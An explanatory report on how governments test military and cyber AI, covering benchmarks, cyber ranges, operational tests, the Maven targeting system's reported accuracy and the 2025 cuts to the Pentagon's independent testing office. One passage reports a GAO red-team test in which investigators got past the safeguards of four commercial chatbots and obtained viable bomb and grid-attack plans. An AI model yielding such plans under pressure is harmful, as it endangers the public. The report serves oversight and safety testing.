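# How governments assess the risks of AI in military and cyber systems

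## What governments can test that AI companies cannot

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find targets, plan operations, and attack or defend computer networks. Some of this software comes from defence contractors, and some is built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which private companies develop for the open market. Before a government relies on such a system, or decides how much to worry about one that anyone can buy, someone has to find out what it can do, how it fails and how an enemy could use it. Assessment capability is the staff, information, access, equipment and authority needed to judge those risks independently of the maker. Governments and companies each have parts of this capability that the other lacks.

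### Where AI enters command and cyber work

In a military headquarters, AI mostly takes the form of decision-support software, which sorts information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes what this software does for each member of a staff. The software combines sensor reports, imagery, supply data and social media feeds in one constantly updated store. It uses this data to give an air defender a list of threatening aircraft and the units that could intercept them. It gives an artillery officer likely targets and the batteries best able to engage them, shows a logistics planner which units are about to run out of ammunition, and alerts a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour. Once a person approves a strike, the software can also write the order in the right format and send it to the guns.

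Drafting plans is a less visible use of AI. Under US doctrine, planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours. Staff match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, an escort and a refuelling tanker. They do much of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides. Although no such system exists yet, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that scheduling software like that used by parcel carriers could make these assignments in minutes, which might cut a stage that now takes 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, mostly for human review.

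A person still signs the order, but they decide less than it seems. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that the system has already framed the decision by the time a human authorises force. An officer who approves the top item on a ranked list has judged that item, but not what the software left off the list.

Cyber work divides into finding flaws in software, using them to break in, and keeping others out. Defenders automated early, at first by matching files against the signatures of known malware. According to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), this was no longer enough by 2018, when up to 94 per cent of the malicious programs that researchers discovered could rewrite their own code, so defenders turned to machine learning. Finding flaws helps both sides, since a defender can patch what an attacker would exploit. But defenders have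 to search all their systems while attackers need only one way in, so attackers may gain more from the best models if those models are expensive to run. In September 2025 Withers still described attacks run by AI from start to finish as a future development. Such estimates go out of date within months, which is one reason governments want to make their own measurements.

### Why a good score is not a safe system

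*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for testing military AI under realistic conditions in the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. It defines a model as a component that turns inputs into outputs, and the system as everything that works wholly or partly by means of the model, including sensors, databases, access rules and screens. Engineers may compress a model to fit a smaller computer in the field, which can alter its behaviour, so the department tells its testers to check for such changes.

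A system can be dangerous even when the model inside it works perfectly. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, gives the example of a user who is allowed to see only some of the files in a database. The AI tool connected to that database can read all of them, and its summary reveals what the restricted files contain.

How a model is used matters as much. Suppose an image classifier flags 95 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. On a test set with equal numbers of both, about 99 flags in 100 would be right. On a road network where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, fewer than one flag in ten would be right, even though the classifier's accuracy on each type of vehicle is the same. Out of 100,000 vehicles, it would flag 95 of the 100 launchers and 999 other vehicles. That may be good enough for deciding where to send a drone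 for a second look, but it would be far too unreliable to justify firing.

Conditions in the field also drift away from those in the training data. A classifier trained to find tanks in pictures of European winters may fail in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the confidence score these tools display is often unhelpful, because a classifier can give a wrong answer a high score. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people. There are no accurate models of human behaviour and data on war is scarce, so a forecast of an enemy commander's intentions remains a guess however much the system is tested.

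How a system performs also depends on its users and the enemy. People tend to over-rely on a computer's answer, which is called automation bias. For example, officers who used to double-check reports may stop because they assume the software has already checked them. An enemy can plant false data for the system to learn from (data poisoning) or manipulate its inputs so that it misreads the scene (evasion). Enemies will also change their methods once they understand how the system works, and no fixed score can capture that.

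### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. It is easy to repeat, and it suits hacking well because, as Withers notes, a computer can often check automatically whether an attack on a piece of code has worked. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because scores near the maximum leave little room to distinguish one strong model from another. Egan, Michaels and Withers report in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that on one set of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 36 per cent in 2023 and its GPT-5 scored 85 per cent in 2025.

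In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, ran a red-team test, in which testers play the attacker, on four commercial chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) without telling the developers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four products at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators still got round the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. Experts then confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's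 *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the products. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. The test is therefore fairly strong evidence that skilled people could defeat the safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how far the chatbots advanced a plan that such people might have made anyway.

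A cyber range is an isolated simulated network on which testers measure attack and defence skills. A benchmark task may require finding only one flaw in one program, but on a range the model has to break in, move from machine to machine and reach a goal, and testers can see where it gets stuck. How well the result applies to a real network depends on how closely the range resembles one and whether anyone is defending the range.

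In an operational test, real users work with the complete system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's rules for these tests restrict who may see which data. Developers have the training data and the validation data used to tune the model, and they share an ordinary test set with the testers. The testers also keep a separate set that developers never see. It shares no items with the other sets, allows for false or erroneous inputs, and contains situations unlike those in the training data, so developers cannot prepare the model for it. Testers also assess how much work the system can take on, whether operators can predict what it will do, and whether they notice and react when it misbehaves. Other testers attack the system with poisoned data and evasion attempts.

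This is the most informative kind of test for a military buyer, but the rules the Pentagon issued for it in December 2024 concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They exclude generative AI, an important new technology that includes chatbots, until test methods for it mature.

### What each side holds

Governments' main advantage is that they can make tests more realistic, and much of that realism depends on secret information. Intelligence services know something about how a particular enemy hides its vehicles or breaks into networks, and testers can build that into a trial. Testers also need weapons knowledge, because they can't judge whether an AI's answer is dangerous without knowing whether it is correct. For this reason, Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. *Building AI Readiness in the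 U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration and sceptical of regulation, lists three tasks among those that only the federal government can do: evaluating AI for abilities that affect national security, evaluating foreign AI, and coordinating classified threat assessments.

States also own the operational data, though they can't always get it easily. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine planning software that finds two free aircraft and two free pilots for a strike with a certain missile. Whether those pilots hold a current qualification for that missile may be recorded only in the squadron's own files, so someone has to call the squadron and ask. The Pentagon can get such data, which a company could not, but only after overcoming resistance from its own units, which guard their files closely. Much the same is true of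 military networks, test grounds, and staff with the security clearances to work on them.

Governments get their legal authority to test AI systems largely through purchase contracts. The Pentagon's testers are supposed to work with the officials who buy a system so that the contract gives them access to the developer's computing environment, training data and trained parameters. These contracts do not cover models that companies build for the general market, and US testing of those models is voluntary. In August 2026, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code security for the Pentagon, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This suggests that the agency cannot demand that access.

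A government tester also has no product to sell. Egan and colleagues recall that Google agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its models could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief document on the model three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. The delay need not reflect bad faith, since a company racing its competitors has reason to put the launch ahead of the documentation.

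Developers have the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and its training records, which can show whether it has already seen the questions on a test. They can also supply a version without safeguards, which outside testers need if they want to measure the model's full ability. GAO's investigators used the public products, so their results reflected the safeguards as well as the model's underlying ability. Developers and other private owners also hold most of the computing power, almost 94 per cent of US capacity for AI according to Egan and colleagues, while agencies complain of a shortage of computers that can handle classified work.

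Skilled people may be the hardest thing for governments to acquire. According to the America First Policy Institute, ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and those for a small number of senior posts at $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry must also sell most of their shares in technology companies. Among other remedies, the institute proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. That may be sensible for buying and installing software, but in a testing office, some examiners would spend the rest of the year working for companies whose models they examine.

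The US testing budget is also small. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year. It was known as CAISI until the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that the centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

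### The case against government testing

Governments have no AI product to sell, but they are not neutral, because they plan to use the software they test. A department in a hurry to use a tool is a poor judge of whether it is ready. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, observes that the chief AI officers of US security agencies have to both promote and police AI. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) considers splitting the two jobs but fears that the officials policing AI would then be sidelined. She would rather have Congress set minimum staff numbers for oversight and have those staff answer directly to its committees. Contracts are a further complication. In August 2026, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described officials and companies working out secret safety measures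 while the companies pitched ideas to keep winning federal contracts.

A government that tests AI systems it wants to buy has a conflict of interest. A developer testing its own model arguably has a worse one, and governments can at least separate their testers from their buyers. That separation helps only if the head of the testing office can report an unwelcome result and keep the job.

Secrecy is the more awkward problem because it is also the source of the state's advantage. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that officials who work behind classification are prone to sloppiness and groupthink because nobody with a different outlook can challenge them. AI adds a second layer of secrecy, since even its users cannot see how a system reached its recommendation. Deeks draws on the general record of secret government. She has no count of AI assessments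 that went wrong in secret, and nobody outside government could compile one. One objection is that some tests cannot be public, because publishing an exam on weapon design with its answers would teach people how to design weapons. GAO withheld its prompts for that reason. But a tester can keep the questions secret and still publish what was tested, when, with what access, and whether the result changed anything.

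Another concern is delay, since the America First Policy Institute warns that a hold-up of a few months can make an AI purchase obsolete. Egan and colleagues also take the danger of heavy rules seriously. They note that organisations in the European Union contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and to 5.2 per cent in 2024, though they grant that regulation alone does not explain the decline. Their counterexample is aviation, where early airline leaders asked for federal rules because the public would not trust flying without them. The industry grew enormously after the United States created a single aviation authority in 1958. The analogy is loose, as they admit, because AI failures are often harder to see than aircraft failures.

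Much of the dispute is over whether testing must finish before use begins. The Cipher Brief's contributor would test a tool for its specific mission, deploy it, and keep monitoring it, with thresholds agreed in advance for pausing or withdrawing it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want new tools in command centres during real operations so that engineers can learn from the results. No test ground is as realistic, but mistakes made during operations have real consequences. That trade-off seems reasonable for an ammunition schedule, which a sergeant can correct by radio, but it is much harder to defend for choosing targets.

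### Who checks the testers

Outsiders can judge the quality of an assessment in several ways, and classification makes each one harder in a different way. In the United States, the main two are through Congress and the courts. Both tend to react after the event, as Deeks said in a lecture that Carnegie Mellon University reported in March 2026.

Legislators on the relevant committees can see classified material, but they often lack the staff and technical knowledge to use it, and they cannot discuss it with outside experts. They also may not know what to ask for. Patel notes that if an intelligence report relies on an AI tool and nobody mentions it, Congress has no reason to look into it. Deeks proposes that the executive branch report to Congress on military AI as it does on covert action. Patel doubts that this model fits, because a covert operation is a single event, while a decision-support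 system may run continuously. Someone would have to define which of the system's thousands of outputs must be reported.

Auditors can test AI systems themselves, as GAO did with chatbots. The test was unusual for an office that normally reviews government programmes, and it was possible because the chatbots were on public sale. Even so, readers cannot tell from the published findings which chatbot produced which plan. An auditor needs clearance and the agency's cooperation to examine a classified system, and the public may get only a summary of the findings, or nothing.

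Courts can act only when someone knows enough to bring a case. US judges also largely defer to the executive on national security, and the government has only a limited duty to explain its decisions, as the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* observes. Patel offers one encouraging precedent. Congress ordered a declassification review of important rulings by the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and the government published many of them in redacted form, even though they concerned programmes it had long hidden. She takes this as a sign that agencies could reveal more about their AI than they claim they can.

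Freedom-of-information law gives any citizen the right to request records, but the US act exempts those that are properly classified, and requesters cannot easily contest the classification of a document they have never seen. Unclassified files can also be hard to get. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in autumn 2026, describes a suit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had reached an agreement with the government in September over papers on the voluntary testing programme. A White House office then declined to release key documents.

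The press depends on people willing to talk. The Associated Press learned of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House from two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect staff still there. Reporters can discover in this way that a programme exists and who runs it, but they are less likely to learn its results. When the NSA's deputy director spoke publicly about model testing in August 2026, he did not even say which companies were taking part.

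## The Maven targeting system in US and NATO command

The Maven Smart System is the main AI software that US commanders use to find and strike targets. It began as a project to spot objects in drone video, and it now combines sensor data, maps, target lists and strike orders in one program. The Pentagon has said very little about how often the system is wrong, though it has said a good deal about how fast it works.

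### From drone video to a map for commanders

In April 2017, Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the team that became Project Maven. Its first product, an algorithm that picked out objects in video from reconnaissance drones, reached the Middle East that December, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. US forces were filming far more video than they could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast about the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot.

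Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted something like Google Earth for war, a map on which an officer could click on a dot, take its coordinates and aim a weapon at it. He took the idea to Palantir, a US data-analysis company. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Project Maven, which still develops recognition algorithms, from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays the algorithms' results alongside other data.

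The platform spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, meant for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to about $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, 2025). Every combatant command had Maven by March 2026, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior official said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The software has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*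 (Croxton, 2026).

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, giving it a regular place in the budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that he moved oversight from the agency that analyses satellite imagery to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office's job is to get AI into use, and its head, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September that Maven's results were "magic on the battlefield". He may be right, but his enthusiasm for Maven makes him an odd choice to oversee it.

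### One target, from sensor to strike

In an exercise in the summer of 2020, soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps, the US Army's rapid-response headquarters, were studying satellite images in their command post in North Carolina. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which quotes Bloomberg, a program had scanned the same images moments earlier and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

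Maven now handles many more kinds of data, but a target still goes through much the same stages, starting with the platform collecting data. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different rooms.

The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model finds something that resembles a target and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst then checks the label. This is the first human decision, and it concerns only what the object is.

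Nomination is the first step in deciding whether anyone may attack a detected object. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how staff locate each candidate, remove those that are not lawful targets and rank the rest. The difference between a detection and a target matters legally. Early in the Ukraine war, US officers passed the Ukrainians what they called "points of interest", according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Manson says the officers chose such terms to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

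The platform then sends the request up the chain of command, where an officer approves or rejects it. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and launchers for the target by time to strike, distance and fuel. A user picks one and orders the strike. Afterwards the same screen shows sensor footage of the result, and staff can store their damage assessment there.

Language models were added later, and Anthropic's Claude filled that role on classified networks until the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026. According to Manson, the language models speed up the steps around the targeting decision but do not find targets in images. A former Maven technology chief told her that they can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. That could be useful, but an officer who reads the patterns without checking the detections also risks relying on the language model's errors.

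Published figures cover the time for the whole sequence but not how long each person spends on it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, said in 2024 that soldiers could complete a target pass in under a minute, C4ISRNet reported. In March 2026, Stanley said that what he had just demonstrated on Maven once took hours. Neither man said how much of the remaining time people spend checking the image or the law.

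Army leaders say they want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. A cell of 20 people who shared the work equally and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision. Nobody has published evidence that a unit has reached this goal.

### What the exercises measured

Probasco's study for the Georgetown centre CSET is the most detailed public account of Maven in use. Her team interviewed current and former members of the XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. In June 2023 they also watched one development exercise in the Scarlet Dragon series, in which soldiers and engineers progress from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets.

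Probasco's study is best known for finding that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The comparison concerns efficiency, and it comes from exercises, where nobody shoots back and the organisers know where the targets are. Probasco set out to explain how the army built the system and deliberately left out details of its use, so her study can't settle how accurate Maven is.

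It does describe how the testing worked. The developers delivered new versions in 90-day cycles, and the corps tried them in the exercises. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. MORSE worked for the programme it was testing, unlike the Pentagon's independent testing office. The department cut that office's staff in 2025. When the Pentagon's inspector general praised the project in 2022, the praise was for its contract management.

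Soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is the clearest public case of a test result changing how the army used Maven, and it depended on users noticing the problem. Cogbill gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

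The few public accuracy figures come from the press and describe older versions of Maven. According to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Nordot repeats, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms managed about 60 per cent, dropping to 30 per cent in snow. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Engineers retrained them on new satellite images, sometimes overnight, but training a single algorithm could require 10,000 labelled pictures.

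Developers have had years to improve these models, so the figures are not a reliable measure of Maven's accuracy today. They are still good evidence that a model's score in one place does not carry over to another. More recent reporting suggests that the problem persists. Manson says that developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships, and that they sometimes recognised a destroyer. The effort disappointed, partly because the software was hard to fit to many kinds of drone and the algorithms arrived late.

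### An invented example of the error rate

A "success rate" of 60 or 70 per cent usually means the share of real targets that the software finds. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare the targets are, as with the missile launchers on the road network. The number of wrong targets approved then depends on the people who review the alerts.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A detector finds 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. It scans 10,000 objects on each of two battlefields, one with 100 real targets and one with 2,000. If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). The last two rows of the table assume that reviewers approve every real target and some of the false alerts.

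| Invented figures, 10,000 objects | 100 real targets | 2,000 real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
| Other objects flagged | 198 | 160 |
| Alerts that are right | 95 of 293 (32%) | 1,900 of 2,060 (92%) |
| Wrong approvals if reviewers reject nine in ten false alerts | 20 of 115 (17%) | 16 of 1,916 (under 1%) |
| Wrong approvals if reviewers reject half of the false alerts | 99 of 194 (51%) | 80 of 1,980 (4%) |

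Even careless reviewers approve few wrong targets when real targets are common, but accuracy depends mostly on the reviewers when real targets are rare. If they reject only half of the false alerts in that case, half of all approvals are wrong.

A vendor can measure the 95 per cent and the 2 per cent on a test set, although terrain and weather will change both. It cannot state the share of alerts that will be wrong, because that also depends on how many of the objects on the next battlefield will be real targets, which the vendor cannot know. Military intelligence staff can at least estimate this share, because they have some idea of how many launchers an enemy owns and where it keeps them.

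Some planners have argued to Manson that weaker algorithms would be acceptable in a war with China at sea. They reason that once merchant ships and small boats had time to leave an area, almost everything still there would be hostile, so even a crude detector would mostly be right. This argument works only if the civilians have left, which the detector cannot establish, and it does not support using the same software over a city.

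### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after first outlining the requirement. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NCIA, the NATO agency that signed the deal, describes the purchase as one of the fastest in the alliance's history. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that speed "insane by defence standards", since military software is typically out of date by the time it is deployed. The parties did not disclose the price, according to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*.

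The agency expected commanders to start using the system within 30 days, and much of the testing came afterwards. On 22 June 2026, NATO declared that its version had reached full technical operational capability and met all the requirements of the command that uses it. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) says that the alliance tested the system extensively over the preceding year. The one test it describes in any detail took place in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where the software helped write the exercise script and generate the opposing side's responses. That is a reasonable test of planning software, but it reveals little about whether the system can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

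NATO's security board also cleared Maven to run on the alliance's classified network. The clearance concerns how well the system protects secrets, not how accurately it identifies targets.

NATO seems to have the access it would need for a harder test. Colonel Arnel David, who directs its Maven team, says in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the alliance keeps all the data on its own servers and controls every software update. The system has more than 10,000 users. David's team, which had eight people and plans to double in size, mainly works on connecting systems across the alliance.

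The team's AI chief gives an example of a safeguard that NATO can test conclusively. If a country supplies a commercial image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the file keeps it out of the targeting screens. Testers can check this by feeding in tagged images and seeing whether any appear. Image recognition cannot be checked so simply, because its results change with the scene.

### Maven in US strikes, 2024 to 2026

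On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Central Command's chief technology officer confirmed that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, the Iraqi government condemned the strikes and said they had hit civilian sites. Even if both statements are true, they do not show that an algorithm picked those sites. Establishing that would require the record of what the software flagged and what the analysts did with it.

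The 2026 war with Iran was much larger. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was previously possible. Stanley later credited the system with helping to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. These accounts and Manson's reporting leave little doubt that Maven was central to the campaign.

The officials' figures don't show how many of the 13,000 targets the software found. Planners choose some targets long before a war, and others appear or move during the fighting, so the average pace of about 340 strikes a day doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a given target. Planners might have listed a bunker years earlier but reviewed a mobile launcher for only a minute. The officials also gave no count of rejected alerts, or of mistaken strikes or civilian deaths involving Maven's recommendations.

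A count of targets also does not measure success. Bateman, who worked in the Pentagon when Maven began, compares it to the body counts that misled US commanders in earlier wars. Manson makes a similar point about strategy, that a government can use software to find targets faster and still not know whether hitting them will end the war.

### The argument over human review

The military's case for the software starts with the large number of images that nobody looks at. In 2022, the technology chief of a commercial satellite company told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. With such a backlog, even a mediocre detector can be worth having. On the old figures, soldiers find 84 per cent of the tanks in the images they check, and the software finds 60 per cent. If soldiers have time for only half the images, they find 42 per cent of all the tanks,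 while software that scans every image finds 60 per cent. The software will also raise false alerts, but soldiers can spend their time checking those instead of looking at empty desert.

Supporters also expect fewer mistakes. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and could copy a coordinate wrongly each time. Cukor says that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent thinking about it. Maven can also show friendly troops and civilians on the same map as the target. It is therefore plausible that an officer decides better with Maven than without it. CSIS goes further and says that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it infers this from how the software works and does not compare error rates.

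Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve every target. Critics answer that automation bias can turn approval into a formality. If each officer also assumes the previous one checked the target properly, several people can sign off on it without any of them judging it independently.

Soldiers have also deferred to older technology. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members after the system classified the plane as an incoming missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to trust the system. The soldiers who switched off Maven's algorithms showed that deference is not inevitable, but they had spent years developing the software alongside its engineers. The tens of thousands of people who joined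 in 2026 have much less experience of how it fails.

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, shows that a single accuracy figure can resolve little. In April 2024, the magazine +972 cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said the army had used Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army accepted the lists after checking several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

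The 90 per cent would be the share of names that were right, which is a more useful figure than the share of tanks found. If it held for the whole list, 3,700 people would still be wrongly marked. The figure would apply only to the people and the cut-off score in that sample, since a longer list would include less likely suspects. It also depends on whom the army counts as a militant, which outsiders could not check.

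The Pentagon has not published even a disputed figure of this kind for the current Maven. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Palantir was putting civilian protection at the centre of its pitch. Testing whether Maven protects civilians would require comparing its alerts, the officers' approvals and the results on the ground. The armed forces hold those records, so Palantir could not prove the claim on its own.

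## The Pentagon's own testing offices

Only the Pentagon could run a convincing test of Maven. Several of its offices test AI, but most belong to organisations that asked for the system being tested or are buying it. Congress created one office to be independent of those organisations, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian staff to 30.

### From the developer to the independent tester

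The developer tests an AI system first, using its own data. The programme office, which buys the system, then checks whether it meets the contract. It sometimes hires a testing company to do this, as the Maven team did. A failed test costs the developer money and delays the programme office.

The Chief Digital and AI Office develops test methods for the rest of the department. It also now oversees Maven, so it advises on how to test a product whose use it is supposed to expand.

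Test commands inside each service, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, run operational tests. These commands are separate from the buyers and have their own crews, but they report to the leaders of the service that wants the system.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the name of the director's office) oversees them from the defence secretary's staff. DOT&E mostly relies on tests that others run. Its officers choose which programmes to watch, approve or reject the test plans, and write their own evaluation of the results. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans in the year to September 2025. It rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality.

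### What the law protects

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, recount this history in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so no general or admiral can change a bad result before it reaches them. The law also requires the director to give Congress an annual report with a public version.

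DOT&E's duty to oversee testing covers "major" programmes, meaning those above certain cost thresholds and any others that the director or the secretary designates, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a Washington watchdog group. Cost is a poor guide to the risk of AI, since software that ranks targets may cost less than a few aircraft and still influence thousands of strikes. The director may add such software to the office's oversight list, because the criteria include anything that enables a critical combat mission, but does not have to. Maven was not among the ten department-wide programmes that DOT&E wrote up in its report for 2025.

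Many new weapons also take a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that by February 2026 DOT&E's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. GAO, the congressional audit office, heard concerns that the services might be using the fast track to avoid operational tests.

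### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) required dismissal notices to go to the other civilians, and contractor support to end, within a week. The office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days. The existing leaders went on leave, and Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, took over as acting director.

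Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The complaint has some merit because DOT&E's officers review work that service testers have already done, and each extra approval can take time. But Congress wanted that duplication because it provides a second opinion from outside the service. Warren and Norcross write that, as of May 2026, the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

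GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the order. The last row adds up its figures.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
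| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the office's staff before the order at 94, including 82 civilians, while Warren and Norcross cite a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. Depending on the count, the office lost between 63 and 76 per cent of its civilians or civilian posts. By January 2026 it had recovered some posts, mostly in space and cyber. The cyber team had almost as many posts on paper as before, while the land warfare team, which covers most of the army's weapons, had 5, down from 19.

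According to GAO, as quoted in the legislators' letter, the remaining officers took on more programmes, ones in fields they did not know, or both. For about two months they could not access the central store of test data, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed it. They also had less access to secure rooms for classified work. The senior civilians who left had dealt on more equal terms with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programmes, and their departure affected how seriously the services took the office.

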